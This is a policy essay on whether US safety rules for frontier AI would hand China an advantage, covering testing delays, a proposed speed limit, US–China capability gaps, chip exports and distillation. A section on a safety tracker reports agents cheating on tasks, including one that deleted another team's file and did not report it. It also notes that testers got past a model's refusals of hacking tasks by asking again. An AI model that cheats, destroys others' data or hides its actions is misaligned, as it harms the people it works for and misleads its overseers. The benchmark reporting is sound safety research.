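Each percentage point of compute lost to a rule will delay a developer longer if growth in training compute slows. The length of training runs has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and the delay from losing 1% of compute would rise from 2.3 days to 2.9.

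The delay does not grow from year to year. A developer that pays 1% more on every model stays two or three days behind where it would have been. The delay from Alexander's 2% uses up roughly one fiftieth of an eight-month lead (about 243 days), which is within the range Sacks gave.

The 17% estimate would come to 46 days, nearly a fifth of the lead. So someone who thinks a testing law will erase the country's lead has to believe that the law costs frontier developers many times what Alexander and The Future Society estimate, or that its main effect is a delay that these percentages don't include.

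### Delaying a release

If the 30-day government test in Trump's June order were compulsory, it could delay a model's sale by up to a month, or 12% of an eight-month lead. But the developer would lose much less than that in the race to build better models, because it could keep using the new model itself.

Developers' internal use of their own models has become a large part of development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding tool in February 2025. During a 30-day test, Claude could keep writing that code, and Anthropic's researchers could start on the next model.

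The delay would still cost money. A company that had to fund its next model from sales of the last one might lose the whole month of development with every release, while one that has already raised the money from investors loses mainly the sales. The delay also helps the leader, because rivals can't distill a model that nobody outside the company can access.

The actual delay may also be shorter than the testing period the law requires. If a company normally spends three weeks on its own checks between finishing a model and selling it, a 30-day government test that starts at the same time adds only nine days.

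An overworked agency could make the delay much longer, and some Chinese companies waited several months for approval under their country's rules. A deadline prevents this but can weaken the test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a proposal that would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test each frontier model, but would let a developer release the model if the center did not finish in time. The institute points out that the requirement would then have force only if the center had enough staff and tools to keep up. A legislator who wants both a short delay and a real test therefore has to pay for enough testers.

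A release delay matters more if the race is about using AI rather than building it. Alexander expects China to compete mainly on using it. If American factories and hospitals get each model a month late, they start adapting to it a month late. But a month is a small part of the time a factory needs to reorganise around a new technology, and while the model is being tested, government agencies could learn what it can do.

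### Delaying the next model

In his November essay, Amodei proposed what he calls a speed limit. Developers would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule directly targets recursive self-improvement, so it would slow development far more than a release test would.

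The time a developer loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much the model would speed up its research, since researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. If research goes r times as fast with the new model, then during a wait of W days researchers do only 1/r of the work they could have done with it. Making up the rest afterwards takes W × (1 − 1/r) days.

| Length of the wait | New model speeds research up by a quarter | New model doubles the speed of research | No useful work without the new model |
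|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days lost | 7 days lost | 14 days lost |
| 60 days | 12 days lost | 30 days lost | 60 days lost |
| 90 days | 18 days lost | 45 days lost | 90 days lost |

These losses add up, because each new model arrives late and then has its own wait. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop altogether, added up the delay from the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. He assumed that humans would lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude and that nothing useful would happen during each wait. The total was 84 days, which he thought absurdly little.

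Häggström's figure is the most that a lead over China could shrink, since he assumed that research stops completely. On the same assumption, six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay a developer by 360 to 540 days, far more than an eight-month lead. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the delay would be 180 to 270 days, which is still most or all of that lead. In the first year or so the delay would be smaller, perhaps 60 to 90 days for two models that each double the speed.

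The rivals argument is therefore a serious objection to a wait of several model generations that applies only to American companies. In Gan's model of two countries, the risk similarly rose when the leader had to do its research with older AI models. The objection is weaker if rivals are also waiting, or if they depend on copying the leader and so slow down when it does.

Anthropic's recent choices give some idea of how much delay a developer thinks it can accept. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic is also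 moving more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. Six weeks is about 18 times as long as the delay from a 1% testing cost, so a developer that chooses to wait that long can hardly call the testing delay ruinous.

But the company adopted a wait of only 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 for everybody. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap to investor pressure and the need to keep pace with competitors.

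According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The table supports him for a 14-day wait, and probably for the first one or two rounds of a 90-day wait, but not for six rounds unless something also slows China.

### Rules on users, and rules that grow

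Days of training time are a poor measure for rules on the people who use AI. Under Colorado's 2024 act, schools, hospitals, businesses and other institutions that use AI to make decisions must assess each year whether it discriminates, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. Alexander thinks such a law hurts America's position against China more than any testing law does, because it creates fear and bureaucracy for small businesses and non-profits. Some would never adopt AI, some start-ups would fail early, and in other markets one big company with good lawyers would take over.

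The same rule can burden a small firm much more than a large one. The Commerce Department estimated that a frontier developer's reports would take 333 hours, which is about 1.7% of a ten-person firm's working time. For a company with 5,000 employees, the share is 500 times smaller. SB 53 avoids most of this problem. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), its heaviest duties fall only on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's guide, said Colorado's act would take effect later, in June 2026, and noted that lawmakers might still revise the act.

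Someone can accept that today's safety laws cost little and still worry about later ones. Alexander admits that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones, and that he may have underestimated the costs tenfold. He also considers the effect of ten such rules. If each added 10% of the original cost of training, together they would double it. At present rates, that would delay a developer by more than six months, which is most of an eight-month lead.

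There is some evidence that rules expand over time. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year. When Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June, he said that more aggressive regulation might follow if AI became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he also wanted limits on the pace of development. But proposals also shrink, as California's did between SB 1047 and SB 53 and Trump's did between May and June.

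Alexander also argues that small rules now could prevent larger ones later, because governments overreact after disasters, as they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thinks that if safety rules halved the chance of an AI catastrophe in the near future, a 1% cost would probably be worth paying even for someone who cares mainly about the race. He offers no evidence that the rules would do this, but if they shortened the lead by only two or three days, a much smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify them.

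## Measuring whether rivals would gain

The earlier estimates of delay assumed a lead of about eight months. The third premise of the rivals argument, that rivals would overtake a delayed developer or take its place, depends on how long the lead really is and on what Chinese developers do while an American one waits. The fourth premise, that those rivals are more dangerous, depends on how their models behave.

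### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The main official estimate is also eight months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested until then. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. (NIST is the standards agency that CAISI belongs to.)

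CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. It estimated the abilities of 35 models from 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a trend line to each country's best public models, and the American line is about eight months ahead.

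On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, because DeepSeek chose tests on which V4 Pro roughly matched recent American models. The models hardly differ on public tests. On graduate-level science questions, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. But on a private software engineering test built by CAISI, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%, and on a private set of abstract puzzles they got 46% and 79%. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, so CAISI's estimate of the lag deserves more trust than DeepSeek's. CAISI does have an interest in the outcome, since NIST describes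 it as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI, but that could tempt it to exaggerate either the American lead or the threat to it.

Epoch AI instead measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and counts how long it has been since the best American score was no higher. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

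Epoch AI's newer figure is shorter, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is a slightly different comparison, but nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from a study by Mozilla.

The four-month and eight-month figures are closer than they look. Epoch AI's method starts counting on the day an American company makes a sudden jump, so a large gap in ability shows up as a short lag at first. The average gap since January was eight points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

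Comparisons in percentages are harder to use, because a small gap may mean that the models are nearly equal or that the test has become too easy to separate them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark reflects its era, so nobody should measure the whole history of the gap with a single set.

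The lag also depends on the skill. Two evaluations of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out within days of each other in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second on a private test of office work, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,574 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On a joint British and American test of hacking ability, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

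The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested hacking ability since 2023, thinks that gap is closing too. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks.

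Most of these measurements are consistent with a lead of four to eight months, and legislators should check a proposed delay against both ends of that range. A three-month delay would be uncomfortable if the lead is eight months and alarming if it is four.

### China's own testing rules

China has required developers to test generative models before public release since 2023, though some opponents of regulation talk as though such tests must make a country lose the race. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations since 2021. The most important one followed the release of ChatGPT. A company that offers a generative model to the public must register it with the government, and must first ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from inciting people to subvert the state to age discrimination.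 The model has to answer at least 90% of them "correctly", and the company has to screen its training data in a similar way.

These rules slowed companies at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. When the regulation took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to lose more ground. The 14-month gap Epoch AI found dates from the following spring. But the gap then narrowed, and by early 2025 DeepSeek's models were good enough to set off a fall of hundreds of billions of dollars in the value of American technology shares.

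Sheehan thinks policy matters far less than capital, research talent and compute, and he does not claim that the rules caused the recovery. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and resources to build large models. American companies have much more capital and compute, which has since helped them, and Sheehan thinks they have regained some of their advantage over the past year. Caixin Global puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

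Capital, talent and compute can explain how China caught up despite its rules, but not how fast it would have caught up without those rules. China's record therefore disproves only the strong claim that a country cannot compete if it tests models before release.

The Chinese evidence is a weaker guide to what would happen in the United States. The Chinese rule delayed release, so a company waiting for approval could keep training its next model. China was also behind, and a follower can make up some of a three-month delay by studying the leader's work, which a leader can't do in the same way.

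Sheehan also gives some credit to the way China regulated. Officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible". They issued narrow rules on single problems, reused tools from earlier rules and left many details to technical standards that companies helped shape. Regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, and Sheehan thinks years of testing models with them have made enforcement quicker and more reasonable. If American regulators learn the same way, a testing law will cause its longest delays in its first year or two.

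### When slowing the leader slows the followers

Followers learn from the leader, so a delay to the leader may slow them too. They copy published methods, train on the leader's outputs, and find out from its products which ideas are worth pursuing. Suppose a share a of a follower's progress depends on the leader in these ways. If the leader stops for d months, the follower advances by only (1 − a)d months in that time. If the lead was L months to begin with,

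lead remaining = L − (1 − a)d

With an eight-month lead and a three-month delay, five months remain if a is 0, and six and a half if a is 0.5.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader (a) | What a 3-month delay leaves of an 8-month lead | What a 3-month delay leaves of a 4-month lead | Delay that would use up an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 months | 1 month | 8 months |
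| 0.25 | 5.75 months | 1.75 months | 10.7 months |
| 0.5 | 6.5 months | 2.5 months | 16 months |
| 0.75 | 7.25 months | 3.25 months | 32 months |

The formula overstates the lead that would remain after a short delay. A follower eight months behind can keep absorbing those eight months of the leader's work while the leader waits. It slows down only as that work runs out, like the follower in Gan's model of two countries. After a three-month delay, the lead would probably be closer to five months than the formula suggests for any given a.

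But d is smaller than it seems if a rule only delays release, because the developer can keep using the new model for research.

Nobody has measured a, but estimates of compute give a hint. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure it labels speculative, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 16 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored five points lower on Epoch's index. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 16 is about 20 months of growth. But Chinese models were only about seven months behind on average, so Chinese developers were making up roughly a year by means other than compute. Some of that surely came from their own skill at using fewer chips more efficiently, and some probably came from borrowing from the leaders, but these estimates don't show how much each contributed.

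Both sides could cite the events of late 2026. After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers went quiet for about two months. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese column whose title asks whether Moonshot's new model had saved face, reports that they had released only light, cheap "Flash" models since late July, while American companies brought out one flagship after another. Some commentators concluded that the Americans had taken away the Chinese developers' means of catching up.

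The strongest evidence that a is low is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 23 October with the new defences still in place. The model scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a difficult coding test, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 佘 calls it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot attributes the jump in K3's performance to its own inventions, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) and a form of attention (the mechanism that lets a model relate one part of a text to another) that needs less computation. A company cannot get either by training on a rival's answers. China's supply of researchers also makes it plausible that its companies would keep inventing if the Americans stopped.

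That case has two weaknesses. First, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so most of the work behind it dates from before the quiet months. Second, distillation is only one kind of dependence. A company can design its own optimiser and still decide what to build by watching what OpenAI's agents can do.

The evidence is not enough to determine a, so a cautious legislator should assume it is low and ask whether the remaining lead is acceptable. If the lead is acceptable even with a at 0, there is no need to argue further about copying. Otherwise, the case for the rule depends on a guess about a, such as that it is 0.5.

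Followers can also slow down for reasons unrelated to the leader's pace. A November report in EconoTimes, which published *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), predicted that American limits on advanced computing would delay Z.ai's next large model from November into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or longer. If that happens, American developers will have more time to spend on safety.

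### Two American delays in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because the model was so good at hacking. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Rivals carried on during both delays, so the months that followed give some idea of whether they gained.

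When Anthropic held Mythos back, an American competitor was the quickest to benefit. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and UK AISI counts it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. Chinese developers took longer. The security company XBOW, quoted by Aspen Digital, thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if Z.ai had released it six months earlier. Kimi K3's score of 32.2% came in July, three months after Anthropic's decision. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents those results as preliminary, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

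Broader measures did move in China's favour while Anthropic was withholding Mythos. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell from 9% to 6% between May and June, which its analysts attributed to Z.ai's progress. Withholding Mythos cannot have improved Z.ai's model and, if anything, took away a chance to copy. But withholding a model can shrink the measured gap, because comparisons such as CAISI's cover only publicly released models and so leave it out even while the company keeps using it internally.

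OpenAI's delay hurt it more in the rankings. It released GPT-6 Astra in September and did not replace it with GPT-6.2 Astra until 17 November. In between, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, as Franzen reports. Kimi passed it in the month when GPT-6 Astra's successor was due, so someone making the rivals argument can fairly count that as a gain for a rival.

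The gain seems to have been brief. In October, according to 佘, Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on that index from 12 points to three once Moonshot published the weights. By early December, EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis has evidently changed its scale, since K3 scored 57 in July and its stronger successor only 46 or 47, and this may explain part of the wider gap. But OpenAI and Google had also released new models in mid-November. The shelving gave Moonshot no extra research time, since it was building on a model it already had.

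These two delays are poor experiments. In each case, one company decided for itself, its American competitors did not wait, and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Neither case gives a substitution share without figures for how many customers switched. Both delays concerned the release of a finished model. They are decent evidence that a country keeps its lead when one developer holds back one model for a few months, but weak evidence about a rule that makes every American developer wait before using new models in research, as Amodei's speed limit would.

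### Whether the rivals are less careful

Even if rivals do gain, the rivals argument holds only if they are more dangerous than the developer they replace. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results that allow a rough comparison. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 safety benchmarks, and its reward hacking test measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

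The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The four open-weight models cheated much more. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, names Z.ai, Moonshot and the American chip company Nvidia among their makers. But two closed American models cheated even more than the open-weight ones.

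| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated | Compared with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 5 times |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 10 times |
| Best of the four open-weight models | 16.6% | 21 times |
| Worst of the four open-weight models | 44.1% | 55 times |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 64 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 79 times |

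The last column can stand in for w, the factor by which a rival's work is more harmful than the work it replaces. In the invented example earlier, where a developer became 20% safer but lost 2% of its activity, the rule backfired if the rivals' work was more than 10.8 times as harmful. If cheating were a fair measure of harm and OpenAI were the regulated developer, that rule would still reduce harm overall if the lost activity went to Fable 5.2 or, just barely, to Gemini 4 Neon. It would backfire if all the lost activity went to any of the open-weight models.

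For xAI the result is the opposite, because even the worst open-weight model cheated less often than Grok 4.7. A customer who switched to it from Grok 4.7 would be slightly better off. On this test, OpenAI and Anthropic can truthfully say that their Chinese rivals are less careful. Google can say so about Gemini 4 Neon but not about Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table also shows that a customer who leaves OpenAI can do worse with another American company, which an American law would cover, than with a Chinese one.

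The ratios are rough. OpenAI's rate is so low that a few more cheating runs would change every figure in the last column, and the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Cheating on office tasks is also very different from helping someone make a weapon. Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. The order also changes with the danger being tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, while attackers nearly always succeeded against one of Nvidia's open-weight models.

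Whether a developer publishes a model's weights probably matters more than the developer's nationality. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar problem with GLM-5.2, which an evaluation found only a few months behind the frontier on ability but far behind on safety.

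This danger matters less to the rivals argument than it seems to, because a criminal who wants a model without safeguards can download one whether or not Congress regulates OpenAI. Only the additional harm from open-weight models that a rule causes should count against it. That includes harm from ordinary customers switching because the closed models became more expensive or slower, and from any extra ability that open-weight developers gain because the rule helped them catch up.

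Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take safety precautions. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. EconoTimes also describes a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three release tiers by comparing them with the strongest open-weight model and the best model in the world, and sets conditions for publishing weights. China Daily is a state newspaper, and nobody can yet hold DeepSeek to a document that others attribute to it. Still, both reports describe more than a critic would expect from companies that did not care about safety at all.

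China's strict testing rules offer little reassurance to an American who fears a careless rival. Chinese developers face tougher testing before release than American ones, but Sheehan says the 2023 rule is mainly meant to keep models from producing content that breaks China's controls on information. Later rules cover labels on AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and lost jobs. None of these is among the four risks that Anthropic wants an outside body to test for, which include biological weapons and loss of control.

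The other worry is that the Chinese government would use powerful AI to dominate other people. Measures of cheating and safeguards cannot settle this, because a model could pass every test on Gray Swan's list and still be used that way. The rule that models must answer 90% of sensitive questions "correctly" is more relevant, because it shows that the Chinese state already decides how the country's public models answer political questions.

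## Checking what developers do for their own rivals

When a company says that a rule would help Chinese developers, a legislator can compare the rule's effect with what the company already does to help them, preferably in a single unit such as days of America's lead. If a company objects to a rule that would shorten the lead by five days but sells something that shortens it by five months, its objection is not mainly about the lead. Its prediction about the rule may still be correct, but the legislator has learned how much of the lead the company would give up for money.

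American companies can strengthen Chinese developers by selling them chips, publishing model weights or research methods, selling access to models that rivals then distil, and failing to prevent theft. Nvidia sells chips, Meta has given model weights away, and OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models, so a committee shouldn't hold Nvidia's sales against OpenAI. But it can ask anyone who opposes a safety rule because of China what they think of those sales.

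### Chip sales

Chinese developers badly want American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips provided 90% of China's AI compute before the export controls, and Chinese chipmakers cannot replace that supply. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, which the think tank considers a very aggressive assumption, they would provide only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

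Nvidia has lobbied for years to sell more chips to China. On 3 December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and then Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors, Fortune (2025) reported. The following month the government began to consider applications to export the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. This followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The official in charge of export controls then pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

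In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the controls, estimates how much AI computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, it would gain 1.3 to 6.7 times as much. The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia's newest chips can do faster, less precise 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 cannot, and nobody knew how much American developers would use it.

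The table compares these figures with Scott Alexander's estimate for safety laws and his figure for smuggling, which he took from another IFP report. The last column shows how long training compute takes to grow by the same factor if it grows fivefold a year, the rate used earlier for testing costs.

| What changes | American compute advantage before | American compute advantage after | Equivalent growth in training compute |
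|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laws add 2% to training costs | 10 times | 9.8 times | 4.5 days |
| Smugglers carry on at their usual rate | 31 times | 10 times | 8 months |
| Unlimited H200 sales, 8-bit arithmetic | 21 times | 1.3 to 4 times | 12 to 21 months |
| Unlimited H200 sales, 4-bit arithmetic | 49 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times | 15 to 23 months |

The table's figures don't measure months of lead in the models themselves. Chinese developers have stayed much closer than their compute would suggest, so a change in compute probably moves the lead by less than the table implies. The table probably overstates the effect of the safety laws for the same reason, though, and on these figures unlimited H200 sales would reduce the lead by at least 80 times as much as the laws would.

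Actual sales stayed far below the unlimited case. IFP estimated that the January rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, about four times as much computing power as China could make that year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped without explaining why. By then Beijing had restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. Most of the damage IFP feared did not happen, more because of Beijing's restrictions than because of Nvidia's decisions.

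Beijing's restrictions also weaken the main defence of the sales, which is that they keep China dependent on American technology. A government that leaves 600,000 chips in storage to avoid dependence is unlikely to abandon its own chip industry because Nvidia offers it more. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes another defence from Huang, that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". That is a reasonable point about American exports and jobs, but it has little to do with which country leads in AI. Brookings published a more careful case for looser controls, arguing that if superintelligence isn't close, strict controls may be ineffective and cut American suppliers off from the world's largest chip market. It relied on evidence that AI progress had levelled off, but progress in 2026 has made that evidence out of date.

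Some people say that chip controls only teach Chinese engineers to do more with less. Alexander asks whether America should then pass safety laws a hundred times stricter, since these would also leave its own developers with fewer chips and teach them the same lesson. Others want to keep the American lead modest so that China doesn't panic and work harder. Alexander answers that they can't then object that a safety law might shrink the lead.

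The inconsistency is clearest in Sacks, who opposed safety regulation because of China and also worked to loosen the chip controls. His views can be consistent if winning the AI race means, as Transformer quotes him saying, that "the world runs on the American technology stack", because selling chips is then part of winning. But if market share is what counts, a testing law that shortens the lead in model quality by a few days hardly matters either. Nvidia can make the same argument more easily, because Huang plays down the risks of AI anyway.

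### Smuggled and rented chips

Some American chips reach China without permission. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

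*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is about a million chips, or as many as the January rule would have allowed Nvidia to sell legally.

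Some of their evidence comes from customs records. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia is therefore counted in China's figure but not in Taiwan's. The customs category includes ordinary, unrestricted servers, so AI chips don't explain the whole gap. But servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian figures cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, a price that only AI servers reach.

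Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was possible because the law covered selling chips but not using them remotely. In November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule to close this gap (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Data centres now need a licence to provide significant compute from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need one to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, unless the buyer is American-owned.

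Nvidia says it has built technology that helps verify where its chips are, though Huang admitted that some customers or countries may refuse it. Alexander points out that safety advocates have been asking for location checks on chips, which would make smuggling harder. Anyone who opposes safety rules to protect a lead over rivals should at least support these checks.

Senators now cite the race as a reason to regulate an American company more tightly. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the opening statement of the Republican chairman, Tim Scott. He said, "Losing this race is not an option," then asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology without constant oversight.

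### Open weights and published research

Meta released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 onwards, and anyone in China could download them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version for military use, which Meta's licence forbade. Meta also funded the American Edge Project's advertisements about the AI race. In an essay that year, Zuckerberg argued that China's spies would steal closed models anyway, so keeping weights secret mostly hurts everybody else. The risk of theft is a better reason to guard weights properly than to publish them, though he is right that secrecy only helps if it works.

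Publishing open weights helps China less than it used to, because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have been building products on them. An American company that publishes a model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro gives Moonshot little that it doesn't already have. The charge of inconsistency would be serious again if a company published weights that were ahead of every Chinese model while telling Congress that America's lead was valuable.

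It is harder to fault developers for publishing research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and Chinese developers have used it since. American developers later became more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's design, citing competition as well as safety. American engineers also read the methods that the Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes. Nobody has a good estimate of how much either side gains, and a ban on publishing would also stop researchers from sharing ways to make models safer.

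### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival learn from a closed model's answers without seeing its weights, so it doesn't have to work out good answers for itself. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies went through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and a grey market of proxies known as transfer stations. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When one route closed, their software switched to another.

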